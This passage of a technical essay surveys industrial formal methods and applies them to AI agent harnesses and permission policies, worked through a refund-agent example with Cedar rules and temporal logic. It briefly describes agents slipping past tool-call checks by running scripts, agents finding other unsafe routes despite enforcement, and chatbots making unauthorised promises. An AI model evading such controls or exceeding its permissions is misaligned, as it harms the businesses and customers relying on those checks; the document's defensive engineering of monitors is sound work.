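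A second project gives a rough comparison with testing. One team's algorithm had a bug that several reviews missed and that surfaced only after months of tests. An engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing the specification, and the model checker then found the bug in seconds. It also showed that the team's reviewed fix did not work, because the same failure could still happen another way. The engineer knew there was a bug, which may have influenced the specification. The flaw in the fix is better evidence because nobody knew about it in advance.

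When Newcombe and Rath's group presented TLA+ to other engineers, they called their talk "Debugging Designs" and described TLA+ as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code". At first they avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof". A team working on S3, Amazon's file storage service, asked for help straight after seeing the talk. It had been about to write its own program to try every possible execution of a new network algorithm, which is what a model checker does. Several engineers preferred to start with PlusCal, a notation that looks more like ordinary code and that a tool translates into TLA+.

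By 2014, seven teams had used TLA+ on ten systems. Newcombe and colleagues list specifications of 102 to 939 lines, and say that engineers at every level got useful results after two to three weeks of learning, which some did in their spare time.

The report acknowledges what the method missed. The team failed to find a liveness bug in one algorithm because it had checked only safety properties. TLA+ also did not help predict slowdowns, such as when delayed requests cause customers' programs to retry and add to the load. Engineers also had no way to know whether the code matched the verified design.

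### P and the change to S3

Enthusiasts wrote most of those early specifications. Many engineers struggled with TLA+, so Amazon adopted P, a language that Desai and other researchers had described in a 2013 paper. P's best-known use was for a change to S3. Before the change, a program that saved a new version of a file and immediately read it back could receive the old version. Amazon wanted every read after a completed write to return the new data, a guarantee called strong read-after-write consistency.

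The hard part was the index, which records where each S3 object is. Engineers had to change its protocols while the service kept running at enormous scale. Brooker and Desai write that the team modelled the new protocol in P and removed several design errors early. Model checking also gave the team enough confidence to include optimisations it would otherwise have considered risky. Amazon announced the new guarantee in December 2020.

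ter Beek and colleagues, one of whom works at Amazon, credit a different tool. They say that engineers specified and verified the consistency properties in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proof, and that the checks run automatically on each change to the code, ahead of ordinary tests. The accounts are compatible if P covered the design of the protocol and Dafny the code, but neither makes this division explicit. Anyone who cites S3 as a success for one particular tool should therefore be careful.

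Amazon also used formal models to make systems faster. In its Aurora database, a transaction that touches several machines has to take effect on all of them or on none, so the machines exchange messages to agree on the outcome. Engineers modelled this protocol in P and TLA+ and found that they could cut the exchange from two network round trips to one and a half without breaking any safety property. Brooker and Desai say that such gains are common among teams that adopt formal methods, because writing a protocol down precisely helps engineers understand it better and a checker lets naturally cautious people try bolder designs. They do not say how many hours either project took.

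### Infer at Facebook

The static analysis tool Infer looks for general kinds of error, such as using a reference that points to nothing or failing to release memory. Specialists built the checks for these errors into the tool, so the developers of Facebook's mobile apps did not have to write a specification. But Infer has to approximate what a program might do, and ter Beek and colleagues explain that such approximations can lead to false alarms, missed errors or both.

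Facebook's engineers first ran Infer overnight and gave developers a list of possible errors. Developers ignored almost all of it. The engineers then set Infer to run whenever a developer submitted a change and to post its reports as code review comments. Developers fixed most of the errors reported this way, although the analysis itself had not improved. A developer whose change is under review still remembers the code and expects to revise it, whereas a list of old errors requires somebody to work out who should fix each one and to interrupt other work.

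### Conditions that made the methods pay

Five conditions recur in these cases, but no case meets all of them in full.

| Condition | Chip arithmetic | Paris line 14 | TLA+ at Amazon | P at Amazon | Infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly failures that testing missed | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| A small, stable core | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | General properties only |
| Notation close to the engineers' own | No | No | Partly | Yes | None needed |
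| Results inside the normal workflow | Yes | Yes | At the design stage | Mostly at the design stage | Yes, after the change |
| One specification, several uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, across many programs |

Intel had the clearest example of a costly failure. The Lyon project went over budget and fell behind schedule, and RATP wanted to avoid similar trouble, as well as accidents, though none had happened. The S3 team had not had a public disaster but was worried about a difficult change. A single crash of a mobile app does very little damage by comparison, but each of Infer's reports also takes very little effort. The effort therefore has to be small relative to the damage it prevents, and a company without expensive failures can still benefit from a check that takes very little work.

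The core was small in every case where people specified a particular system. Matra proved only the metro's safety software. Amazon's specifications described the algorithms in a few hundred lines. Amazon's designs changed constantly, so "stable" describes the required properties rather than the designs. A database must not lose data it has confirmed as safely stored, however its engineers reorganise it. The refund shop's rule that no order gets a second refund would also still apply if the shop replaced its language model.

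Familiar notation seems to be the easiest condition to do without. Intel wrote its specifications in a specialised language, and B requires a good deal of mathematics. Both efforts relied on dedicated experts. Kaivola and colleagues wrote that two of the skills their team needed were "still something of a black art". Hiring experts works when one group can write all the specifications for a product. Familiar notation mattered much more at Amazon, which wanted many separate teams to check their own designs.

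The evidence for putting results into the normal workflow is stronger, because Facebook changed little except when and where developers saw the reports. Intel's experience supports this too. Kaivola and colleagues mention a common complaint that formal verification is "usually late", and two of their five misses came from late work. Nightly runs mattered because the design changed every day, and a proof about last month's version would have been little use to the designers. TLA+ met this condition less well, because engineers used it while designing but it did not automatically check the code they wrote afterwards. Amazon later built PObserve to compare the logs of running systems with P specifications.

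The work of writing a specification is easier to justify when the specification has several uses. After DynamoDB's launch, Rath added a new feature for moving data between data centres to the existing specification, and the model checker found a subtle bug in the feature's first design. Intel reran its Pentium 4 proofs on the next version of the chip and found a complex arithmetic error. Each proof also relied on assumptions about the signals arriving from the rest of the chip, and a tool turned these into checks that ran during ordinary simulations. Many of the assumptions turned out to need correction. Engineers using B produce the program from the same model they prove.

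Some of the companies also had to wait years for results. RATP and its partners paid for five years of tool development, and about fifteen years passed between the Pentium bug and Intel's account of replacing tests with proofs. Kaivola and colleagues attribute part of their success to code and experience from earlier projects. Amazon's use of TLA+ is an encouraging exception, since one engineer got a valuable result in weeks with existing free tools.

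### Reports by the people who succeeded

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with a stake in it. Intel engineers wrote the Intel papers, Amazon engineers wrote the Amazon papers, and a toolmaker supplied part of the history of line 14. A team that spent a year on formal methods and gave up has little reason to publish, and its employer may not allow it. Lamport says in *Industrial Use of TLA⁺* that companies usually don't discuss how they do engineering and almost always keep their specifications private. He learned about Intel and Amazon through personal contacts. Bentley likewise complained that case studies of checking commercial processors were very rare, although engineers could learn as much from other teams' successes and failures in this field as in better-documented ones.

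Surveys do not remove the problem. Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues compared their survey of industrial use with those of the previous twenty years, but illustrated it with highlights. Ter Beek and colleagues chose their examples using their own expertise, to argue for more teaching of formal methods. They knew of only one proper cost-benefit analysis, for railways, and acknowledged that most of the evidence for benefits is qualitative. In the 2020 expert survey, only 2.3% of the specialists said there was no return on investment, but the survey did not include people who had rejected the methods.

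The list of conditions has the same weakness, because it comes from successes, and failed projects may have met the same conditions. We cannot tell from these cases how often a company with a costly failure, a small core and a good notation would succeed. Claims that no other method would have found a given bug are also matters of judgement, because no company ran two equally funded teams, one with formal methods and one without, and compared the results. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, the 2015 version of the Amazon report, makes such a claim in its opening summary.

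Comparisons within a single company are less exposed to this bias because they include an attempt that went badly. Developers ignored Infer's reports in one arrangement and acted on them in another. Intel's engineers considered proof poor value when added to testing but competitive when it replaced testing. Marc Brooker co-wrote both the 2014 report, in which engineers learned TLA+ in two to three weeks, and the later article, which says that many engineers struggled with it. The first alone would have given readers too favorable a picture, and other early success stories may never have been corrected.

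Sometimes an outsider confirmed a result. Lamport quotes an account by Chuck Thacker of Microsoft, who was working on a TLA+ model of the Xbox 360's memory system when the model revealed a bug. IBM, which supplied the chips, first said the bug could not happen. A couple of weeks later, it conceded that the bug was real and that its tests would have missed it. Thacker believed the bug would have made the consoles freeze after about four hours of use.

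Lamport also repeats a story from Wayne about the search software Elasticsearch. In March, an engineer used a TLA+ model to find a bug that nobody had reported, although the software had been in use for years. The developers fixed it in a new version the next month. Later, a user still running the old version reported a strange fault, which turned out to be caused by the same bug.

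## Deciding which parts of an agent system to specify

The successful industrial projects each specified a small part of a system, such as a metro's safety software. A team building an agent can find its own small part by listing in prose what the system must and must not do, and asking four questions about each requirement:

1. Can the harness observe everything the requirement mentions?
2. Is there a point at which software can stop a violation, or at least detect it?
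3. Will the rule still apply after the next change of model or prompt?
4. Would breaches cost more than the specification?

A requirement is a good candidate for formal specification if the answer to all four questions is yes. If any answer is no, the team can change the system, reword the requirement, or leave it to prompts, tests and human review.

### What the harness can observe

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) says that guaranteeing enforcement depends on a rule language with a precise meaning and, typically, a well-defined set of actions. The refund agent's actions are calls to its three tools. The rule that a refund may not exceed the amount paid involves only an order and two amounts, all of which the harness can read. A rule that customers need a good reason for a refund is harder to enforce, because the reason exists only in the conversation.

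*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a difference between retail and airline business rules. The retail rules depend on the system's state, such as order records. Some of the airline rules depend on what the customer said, so software must first extract the stated reason for a cancellation from the conversation. The harness can check that the extracted reason is on the permitted list, but not that the extraction was correct or that the customer was honest.

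*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. Language models extracted and sorted 1,361 rules, and people checked a sample of the labels. Only 17% of the rules were purely about reasoning, communication or style, such as "Always explain your reasoning before changes." Another 38% concerned the contents of files, 29% concerned a single event, such as running a command, and 16% concerned several events that software would have to remember, as in "Run the full test suite before committing."

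Of the 1,361 rules, 83% concerned something a computer could observe, but only about a quarter of these named every command and file that a checker would need. For example, a checker can't use a rule about "the full test suite" until somebody specifies which command runs it. Only about 300 rules were specific enough to formalise as written. The share may be lower in other businesses, since programmers' rules are mostly about files and commands.

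### Where software can intervene

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the harness can prevent a violation only if it evaluates the action before carrying it out, because afterwards it can only record the violation. The refund tool is a good place for a check because the money moves only when the tool runs.

This works only if agents have no other way to pay out money. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that writes a script containing a forbidden command and runs the script later. A check on tool calls detects the request to run the script but not the command inside it. If the shop gave its agents access to a command line and left the payment service's password where they could read it, an agent could pay a customer without calling `issue_refund`.

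Inspecting every script would not fully solve this. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that no filter can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one while letting all others through. They also construct an agent that runs one program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe means predicting whether the first program finishes, and no algorithm can do that for all programs. A list of approved tools does not help if one of them runs arbitrary code, because the agent can pass it the dangerous program as data.

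This theorem is about what programs do when they run. To enforce a rule about a request, such as a limit on the amount, the harness only has to compare two numbers. A filter can block every dangerous program if its owner accepts that it will block harmless ones too. The shop's easiest solution is to give its agents no command line.

### Whether the rule lasts and is worth its cost

Rules about money, orders and approvals usually outlast a particular model, because they come from the business. Other rules work around a particular model's weaknesses. For example, if the shop's current model sometimes misreads amounts, a developer might make the agent look up every order twice. The next model may not need this, and a formal version of the rule would then only slow the agent down. Some rules have a lasting purpose, but their details change. A project will probably always want tests to run before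 a commit, but the test command may change, so the specification should take the command from a setting.

The harm from a breach depends on its size, how often it could happen and whether anybody can undo it. Stoica and colleagues list some expensive breaches. Air Canada's customer service chatbot misinformed a customer about whether a ticket could be refunded, and the airline was eventually ordered to honour what the chatbot had said. A Chevrolet chatbot agreed to sell a late-model car for one dollar. A limit on refunds takes little work by comparison, just a few lines of code and a short argument that they are correct. An occasional badly worded email rarely justifies any formal work.

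### Treating the model as an arbitrary component

Engineers can work around a model's unpredictability by assuming that it may output anything and proving a property of the software around it, the harness. The resulting claim has the form "for every possible model, every run of the harness with that model satisfies the property".

Suppose the harness refuses any refund request that exceeds the amount paid. A request within that limit satisfies the rule. If the model outputs a larger request, outputs nonsense, writes an email or does nothing, no money moves, so the rule still holds. These cases cover every possible output, so the proof doesn't depend on how intelligent or well trained the model is. It remains valid when the shop changes models, or when a customer's message manipulates the model.

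Several recent systems start from this assumption. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision". *LACUNA* (2026), a system in which the model writes small pieces of a program, offers guarantees that hold "against any model, honest or not". In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a harness built at Amazon and written in the theorem prover Lean. They assume that an attacker already controls the model and chooses its tool calls, and ask what those calls can do.

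A team can also apply the idea without proofs. Joshi tested a harness by replacing the model with a script that returned chosen replies, including difficult ones such as a reply cut off halfway. The harness displayed and stored a cut-off reply as if it were complete. It met 11 of the 30 items on a checklist and failed 14, and the other 5 went untested. This was one developer's assessment of one harness, but it suggests that ordinary harness code has many faults.

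### The precedent of Firecracker

Amazon had already used this approach for a different kind of untrusted component, the programs that its Lambda service runs for many customers on shared machines. A program called Firecracker puts each workload in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer that should be unable to affect the others. Firecracker's designers assume that everything inside the virtual machine is malicious from the start.

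The guest still needs a disk, so Firecracker simulates one. To read from it, the guest writes a request in its own memory, listing the areas of memory the disk may read from and those it may write to. The technical standard requires all the readable areas to come before the writable ones. A malicious guest can ignore the standard, so Firecracker has to check the order.

The Kani project (2022) showed how to use Kani, a model checker for Rust programs, to prove that a simplified version of this code makes the check correctly. The property to prove was that if Firecracker accepts a request, the request's areas are in the right order. Engineers replaced the guest's memory with a stand-in that could return any value, or an error, each time Firecracker read from it. Kani covered all the possibilities in a few seconds, while testing them individually would have taken 2⁵¹² cases. When the engineers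 deliberately left out one of the checks, Kani reported an error.

Two engineers spent seven months extending this to Firecracker itself, the Kani project (2023) reports. Their 27 proofs run in about 15 minutes whenever the code changes. AWS's *How Open Source Projects are Using Kani to Write Better Software* says the work exposed five bugs in the code that limits each guest's use of the disk and network, and one in the code for simulated devices. The worst of the five let a guest exceed its limit by up to 0.01%. The bug in the device code let a guest crash Firecracker as it started. These are modest finds for seven months of work, but a serious hole in this boundary could expose one customer's data to another. Brooker and Desai consider proof worth the considerable effort for critical security boundaries of this kind.

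A proof covers only the stated properties of the code it is applied to. In April 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) announced a flaw in another part of Firecracker's device code. The flaw let a guest user with full administrative rights crash Firecracker, and might have let them run code on the host.

### What the proof leaves out

The property proved for the disk code allows Firecracker to reject valid requests. A version that rejected every request would satisfy the same property, even though no guest could use its disk. The proof of the refund limit has the same weakness. Because it assumes nothing about the model, it cannot show that the model will finish a task.

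Agents can complete very few tasks safely and correctly even when software enforces rules on them. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of agents handling customer transactions, in which software blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still achieved both goals in fewer than 5% of tasks, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single result, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most such findings as very low.

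The comparison with Firecracker also fails in one respect, because the shop cares whether its agent refunds the right people, whereas Amazon does not need to know whether a customer's program calculates the right answer. An agent under an attacker's control could obey all three refund rules and still refund every order of up to 200 dollars, once each and in full. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. Their proofs cover what a tool call can do, but not whether the model should have made it, and they write that "nothing says a patch is correct". They have also proved only individual checks, and argue informally that the checks work together.

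### Writing a rule about a whole run

Some rules depend on the order of actions. To state them exactly, Dantas and colleagues treat an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions, *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ. For a completed run, each action can record the tool, its inputs and its result. A safety property is then a formula in temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. The usual version for finite sequences has four main operators, each evaluated at some action in the sequence:

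| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X *p* | There is a next action, and *p* is true there |
| F *p* | *p* is true now or at some later action |
| G *p* | *p* is true now and at every later action |
| *p* U *q* | *q* is true now or later, and *p* is true at every action before that |

Let refund(*o*) be true at an action that successfully refunds order *o*. The shop's rule of one refund per order becomes:

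```
for every order o:   G ( refund(o) → not X F refund(o) )
```

In words, for every order and at every point in the run, if the agent refunds the order, it does not refund that order at the next action or any later one. The X is necessary because F includes the present, so without X the formula would forbid even the first refund.

If an agent looks up order 17, refunds it, emails the customer and refunds it again, the fourth action breaks the rule. A program can detect this using a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) explains that every formula of this kind translates into such an automaton. For one order, three states are enough: not refunded, refunded once, and rule broken. Before each refund, the harness checks whether the call would lead to the third state,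 and refuses it if so. Kamath and colleagues prove more generally that if a run has obeyed the rules so far and the harness adds only calls that keep it compliant, the longer run obeys them too.

Other rules require something to happen eventually. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives the example G(search → F cite), which means that every search must eventually be followed by a citation. This is a liveness property, so the harness has to wait until the run ends to check it, and can report a violation but not prevent it.

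If the shop decides to allow partial refunds up to the amount paid, the rule has to add up amounts, which these four operators cannot do by themselves. The rule also needs a shared record of all refunds, because a record of one agent's actions would not show a refund made by the other agent or one made last week.

### Sorting real requirements

The table below applies the questions about observation and intervention to the refund rules, some of the coding rules collected by Zheng and colleagues, and a few typical business requirements.

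| Requirement | Can software check it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above the amount paid | Yes | The harness has both amounts before any money moves |
| One refund per order | Yes | A shared record of refunds is enough |
| Human approval above 200 dollars | Yes | The harness can require a stored approval for the same order and amount, though not that the person read it carefully |
| Never push code directly to the main branch | Yes | One recognisable event breaks the rule |
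| Run the full test suite before committing | Yes, after a small addition | Somebody has to name the test command |
| Passwords in a certain file must not reach the network | Partly | Software can cut off network access after a program reads the file, but this also stops harmless traffic |
| Cancel a flight only for a permitted reason | Partly | The harness can check the recorded reason, but not whether it is true |
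| Every customer gets an answer | Partly | The harness can see that an email went out, but not whether it answers the question |
| Emails describe the refund policy correctly | No, for free text | Correctness depends on the meaning of the text |
| Explain your reasoning before making changes | No | Software can detect some text, but not whether it is a real explanation |

The shop can move some requirements up the table by changing the system. For example, if the agent has to choose from a set of approved emails, software can guarantee that each one describes the policy correctly, although the agent may still pick the wrong one. If customers select a reason from a form, the harness no longer has to extract it from a conversation. Both changes make the agent less flexible, so they suit routine requests best. Requirements that can't be defined at all need other methods.

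### Specifying the software or the task

Researchers disagree about what an agent's specification should mainly describe. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) want to apply the methods of programming-language research. They would record a run as a log of events, choose a logic for stating rules about the log, and check those rules before, during and after the run. They do not aim to make the agent deterministic. Most of their examples resemble the refund rules, such as authenticating a customer before looking up an order. They find languages like TLA+ attractive where the system has a clear state, but doubt that this approach always works. For instance, when several agents reorganise a large program in different orders, there may be no single invariant that holds at every intermediate step.

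Stoica and colleagues start from the task and want both a statement of what it should achieve and a way to verify the result. "Solve *x*³ − *x* = 0" provides both, since anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. For vaguer tasks, they suggest that the agent ask questions or list its assumptions.

An agent can obey every rule about events and still produce the wrong result, which is the argument for specifying the task. Barke and Murali concede that checking a log against such rules can also miss serious harm. For example, an agent required to answer an email after reading it could obey that rule while leaking a password between the two steps, if no rule covers leaks. They suggest forbidding everything that the specification does not explicitly allow. That would stop this leak, but it would not help an agent choose the right customer to refund.

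However, a correct result does not show that the agent acted properly. Elkoussy and Perez describe a medical agent that recommends the right treatment but skips a required safety check. Task specifications also take more work, because each new request may need its own. The shop can write its refund limit once and apply it to every customer, but it often cannot specify the right outcome of a complaint until somebody has investigated.

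*Soteria* (2026) combines the two kinds of specification. It uses formulas for rules about the run, such as looking up a reservation before cancelling it, and a separate condition on the final state for each task. Researchers can write such conditions for a benchmark because they know the intended outcome in advance. In ordinary business, writing them is realistic mainly for routine requests. When a customer returns an unopened item within the deadline, the shop can specify that the run should end with one full refund and a confirmation email. The shop should still write the rules about the run first, because they also protect it when nobody can specify the right outcome.

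## Specifying what an agent is permitted to do

Formal methods have a longer industrial record with permissions than with any other part of an agent system, because cloud companies had already needed to specify permissions for people and ordinary programs. A permission rule usually allows or denies one request at a time, based on who is asking, for which action, on which resource and in what circumstances. A tool call is also a request of this kind, and Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), says that logic is very good at handling such requests.

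Permission policies also avoid much of the conformance problem, the risk that code does not match its specification. Amazon's engineers could check a TLA+ design and still write code that behaved differently. With a permission policy, engineers check the same text that the computer runs to allow or deny each request.

### Who can reach a resource

AWS customers control access to their data with policies made up of statements that allow or deny requests. A request succeeds if at least one "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does. Suppose a company lets anybody read the files in S3 whose names begin with `reports/`, and then adds statements denying requests from outside its offices. The company wants to know whether an outsider can still read a report. It could try a few requests from outside, but there are too many combinations of account name, file name and network address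 to try them all, and the files are exposed if the "deny" statements miss even one range of outside addresses.

AWS answers such questions with a tool called Zelkova, which Backes and colleagues described in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018). Zelkova translates a policy into a logical formula. The pattern `reports/*` becomes a condition on a string, and a range of network addresses becomes a condition on a number. An SMT solver then searches for a request from a stranger that satisfies the formula. It either returns such a request or establishes that no stranger can read the files, whatever account or address they use.

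AWS uses Zelkova in two features, IAM Access Analyzer, which reports who outside a customer's organisation can reach its resources, and S3 Block Public Access, which checks whether stored files are open to the internet. *A Billion SMT Queries a Day* (Rungta, 2022) reports that use of the solver grew from about a thousand calls a day to a billion within five years. It grew partly because AWS stopped asking customers to write specifications. Access Analyzer lists the outside access that a policy grants, and the customer decides whether each item was intended. For Block Public Access, AWS could write the single property "no public access" once for all customers, much as Infer's developers built in general checks that suited all of Facebook's apps.

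Zelkova's solver can show exactly what a policy allows, but it has no access to the customer's intentions, so a person has to notice when the policy is wrong. AWS's claim that Zelkova verifies that policies "work exactly as intended" is therefore too strong.

### A language small enough to compare

The older AWS policies govern AWS's own services. In 2023, AWS introduced Cedar, a language in which developers write the permissions for their own applications. Each rule in a Cedar policy begins with `permit` or `forbid`. Cedar allows a request only if at least one `permit` rule matches it and no `forbid` rule does.

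The policy language Cedar has no loops or recursive functions, and its rules cannot fetch outside data during evaluation. Its designers chose these limits so that a tool could translate every valid policy into a formula that a solver can always decide, at least in principle (Cutler et al., *Cedar: A New Language for Expressive, Fast, Safe, and Analyzable Authorization*, 2024). The translation is also exact. If the solver reports a request on which two policies differ, they do differ on it, and if it reports none, none exists. A general programming language could not offer this guarantee, since no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike.

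The restrictions limit what rules can express. A Cedar rule cannot add up a list of earlier refunds, so the application has to calculate the total and pass it in. The solver's answer holds for any total the application might supply, but if the application calculates the total incorrectly, Cedar will decide using the wrong number.

A proof about a policy is also worth little if the program that evaluates policies has errors. Brooker and Desai report that AWS first built Cedar in Dafny and proved several security properties of that version. For production, the team wrote a faster version in Rust. It then gave both versions the same inputs and looked for cases where their answers differed, a technique called differential testing. AWS published the code and the tests, so users can repeat the comparison.

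The team later moved the model to the theorem prover Lean. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) reports that the team found four bugs while writing proofs, all in the validator, which checks a policy for mistakes before anyone uses it. Differential testing and other random tests found 21 more in various parts of the system. Many of those tests relied on the formal model for the correct answers. The Rust code itself has not been proved correct, so it could still contain errors that the random inputs never triggered.

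### One containment query in full

A small edit can make a correct policy wrong. A containment query checks whether one policy allows everything that another allows. Engineers use it to review a change by checking whether the new policy allows anything that the old one forbade.

The refund shop's three rules fit in a single Cedar rule, with amounts in whole dollars:

```
permit (
  principal in Team::"refund_agents",
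  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  context.amount > 0 &&
  context.amount <= resource.paid &&
  !resource.refunded &&
  (context.amount <= 200 || context.approved)
};
```

The symbols `&&`, `||` and `!` mean "and", "or" and "not". The harness supplies the facts. It sets `refunded` from the shop's records, and sets `approved` to true only if it finds a stored approval for this order and amount. If the language model could set `approved` itself, the last line would offer no protection. The shop's prose rules do not include the condition that the amount must be above zero. Without it, the policy would permit a refund of minus 50 dollars, and the result would depend on the payment service.

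Now suppose the shop is losing money on items that customers never send back. A manager asks for a tighter policy, under which agents give refunds only after the warehouse has received the item. A developer adds this rule below the old one:

```
permit (
  principal in Team::"refund_agents",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  context.amount > 0 &&
  context.amount <= resource.paid &&
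  !resource.refunded &&
  resource.returned
};
```

The new rule looks strict, and it repeats most of the old conditions. The developer left out the line about approval because the old rule already contains it. To compare the two versions, a tool turns each into a formula. Both rules apply to the same agents, action and type of resource, so those parts can be ignored:

```
Old    =  amount > 0  and  amount ≤ paid  and  not refunded
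          and  (amount ≤ 200  or  approved)

Added  =  amount > 0  and  amount ≤ paid  and  not refunded
          and  returned

New    =  Old  or  Added
```

The question "does the new policy allow anything the old one forbade?" becomes a request to the solver to find values that satisfy:

```
New  and  not Old
```

Any such values must satisfy Added, because New is true only when Old or Added is, and Old is false here. So the amount is above zero and no more than the customer paid, nobody has refunded the order, and the item is back in the warehouse. Given the first three of these facts, Old can be false only if its last condition fails, which means that the amount is above 200 and there is no approval. What remains is:

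```
200 < amount ≤ paid,   not refunded,   not approved,   returned
```

One of the many solutions is a 250-dollar refund on a 250-dollar order, with the item returned and no approval. The old policy forbids this refund because it exceeds 200 dollars and nobody has approved it. The new policy allows it under the added rule. The change was meant to tighten the policy, but it removed the requirement for human approval from every large refund on a returned item.

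The mistake comes from how Cedar combines rules. A second `permit` can only add to what is allowed, so the new rule also failed to stop refunds on items that never came back. The developer should have written a `forbid`:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
unless { resource.returned };
```

If this rule replaces the added `permit`, New becomes "Old and returned". The query is then "Old and returned and not Old", which no values can satisfy because Old would have to be both true and false. The solver reports no solution, which proves that the change permits nothing new for any amount or order.

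The shop should also run the query in the other direction, "Old and not New", to find requests that the new policy no longer allows. It reduces to "Old and not returned", and one solution is a 50-dollar refund for a parcel lost in the post. The customer cannot return an item that never arrived, so the manager probably did not mean to refuse this refund. If neither query had a solution, the two policies would allow exactly the same requests, which is useful to check after an edit meant only to tidy up the wording.

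If evaluating a rule causes an error, Cedar ignores that rule and carries on with the others. An order record with no `returned` field would therefore cause Cedar to ignore the `forbid` rule, and the agent could refund the order. To guard against this, the shop declares which fields each kind of record has, and Cedar's validator rejects any rule that reads an optional field without first checking that it exists. Errors in the validator would therefore have been serious, so the Cedar team wanted proofs about it.

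If last month's policy was already too generous, a new one that is just as generous can still pass a comparison with it. The shop can instead compare every future version with a fixed upper limit, for example: no agent may refund more than the customer paid, or more than 200 dollars without approval. This limit can stay two lines long even though the policy might grow to a few hundred rules over the years.

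### Products for agents in late 2026

Several companies now sell or give away tools that apply these techniques to agents. S&P Global (2026) reports that Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a set of AWS services for building and running agents, became generally available in October 2025. Its policy feature uses Cedar and was still in preview in January 2026. By December, Dickson was describing it as an existing product that enforces rules outside the agent. The agent's tool calls pass through a gateway, a program that checks each call against the policy.

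OpenShell is NVIDIA's open-source system for running agents inside a sandbox. Each sandbox has a supervisor that checks outgoing requests. According to NVIDIA, the supervisor can let an agent read from a web service but not write to it. It also keeps real passwords and keys outside the sandbox and adds them to a request only after the request passes its checks. That would keep the payment service's password away from the refund agent, provided the agent cannot get around the supervisor.

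OpenShell also has a policy prover, which uses formal logic to verify what a policy grants. In the September post *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, Watson (2026) presents the prover as a continuation of work on proving policies at AWS, and builds up from a containment query to the full OpenShell policy. The post is mainly about permission changes. A long-running agent keeps needing access that nobody foresaw, and human review of every request becomes impractical when there are many agents. A solver can identify the changes that grant new access, so people review only those.

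In November, Raman (2026) announced in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* that OpenShell was adopting Cedar for its sandbox policies. The reasons were that tools can always decide how two Cedar policies compare, that Cedar is an open industry standard, and that it offers a route to rules about time. Raman lists a prover and these temporal policies as future work. The next day, NVIDIA said it was contributing OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared infrastructure software, as Barkley (2026) describes in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure*. Both OpenShell and Cedar are "Sandbox" projects there. "Sandbox" is the foundation's name for its entry stage, not a reference to security, and acceptance is little evidence of how well a project works.

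AWS released Greenlight in preview in December 2026. It denies an agent access to all tools and network destinations unless a team allows them (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). A language model drafts rules from the company's documents and tool-call records, and automated reasoning then checks for conflicting rules and for ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Before accepting a change, a team can see which scenarios and recorded calls the change would block. Approved policies go to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox, where the agent cannot alter them.

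Dickson thinks Greenlight adds to what older products like AgentCore's policy feature can do. Before a rule takes effect, Greenlight's solver works through the possible orders of tool calls, and a rule can depend on what has already happened in the task. The solver also searches for permissions that are harmless individually but dangerous together. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) also mentions combinations of access that could let an agent take an unintended action.

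These accounts describe what the product does but include no measurements of how well it works. The Chinese announcement, PR Newswire's *亚马逊云科技推出Amazon Greenlight 让企业真正信任AI Agent*, promises that agents will always stay within their set boundaries. Pogorelec's examples of early use are mostly plans. LoanLogics, a mortgage technology company, wants to check its agents against the thousands of policies that lenders receive, and Delta Air Lines intends to verify that agents follow the airline's rules. Neither has reported how many violations Greenlight stopped or how many legitimate calls it blocked. Cedar has more published evidence, including proofs and bug counts from its developers, but that evidence concerns the language and not the safety of any agent that uses it.

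AWS's documentation is more careful than the announcement, and Dickson praises it for this. As CBINEWS reports, the analysis assumes that tools correctly report what they did. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof does not cover the consequences. A rule written for one spelling of a value does not apply to another spelling, and the solver cannot settle some questions. The permission check covers only the gateway that the team names, and "does not confirm" that the agent cannot reach a different one. Anyone running the refund shop would have to rule that out separately. The shop also has two agents working from one queue, but support for multi-agent systems is still only planned.

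### Rules that depend on earlier actions

A plain permission rule decides each request from the facts supplied with it. The refund rule can still depend on past events, because the harness checks for an earlier refund of the order and passes the result to Cedar. This works well when a few stored facts summarise all the relevant history, but less well when data moves around, for instance when an agent reads a private file, copies part of it into a script and runs the script an hour later.

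Security researchers handle such cases with labels. Each piece of data carries a label that records where it came from or who may see it, and anything derived from it inherits the label. Suppose the shop wants to stop its agents from emailing one customer's details to another. A simple monitor could keep a set of labels, *L*, for each agent, and follow these rules:

```
Start:                      L is empty
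After look_up_order(o):     add the owner of order o to L
Before send_email(c, text): allow only if L contains nobody except c
```

If an agent looks up an order that belongs to Ana and then tries to email Ben, *L* contains Ana, so the monitor blocks the email. The monitor never reads the text, so disguising Ana's address in it makes no difference.

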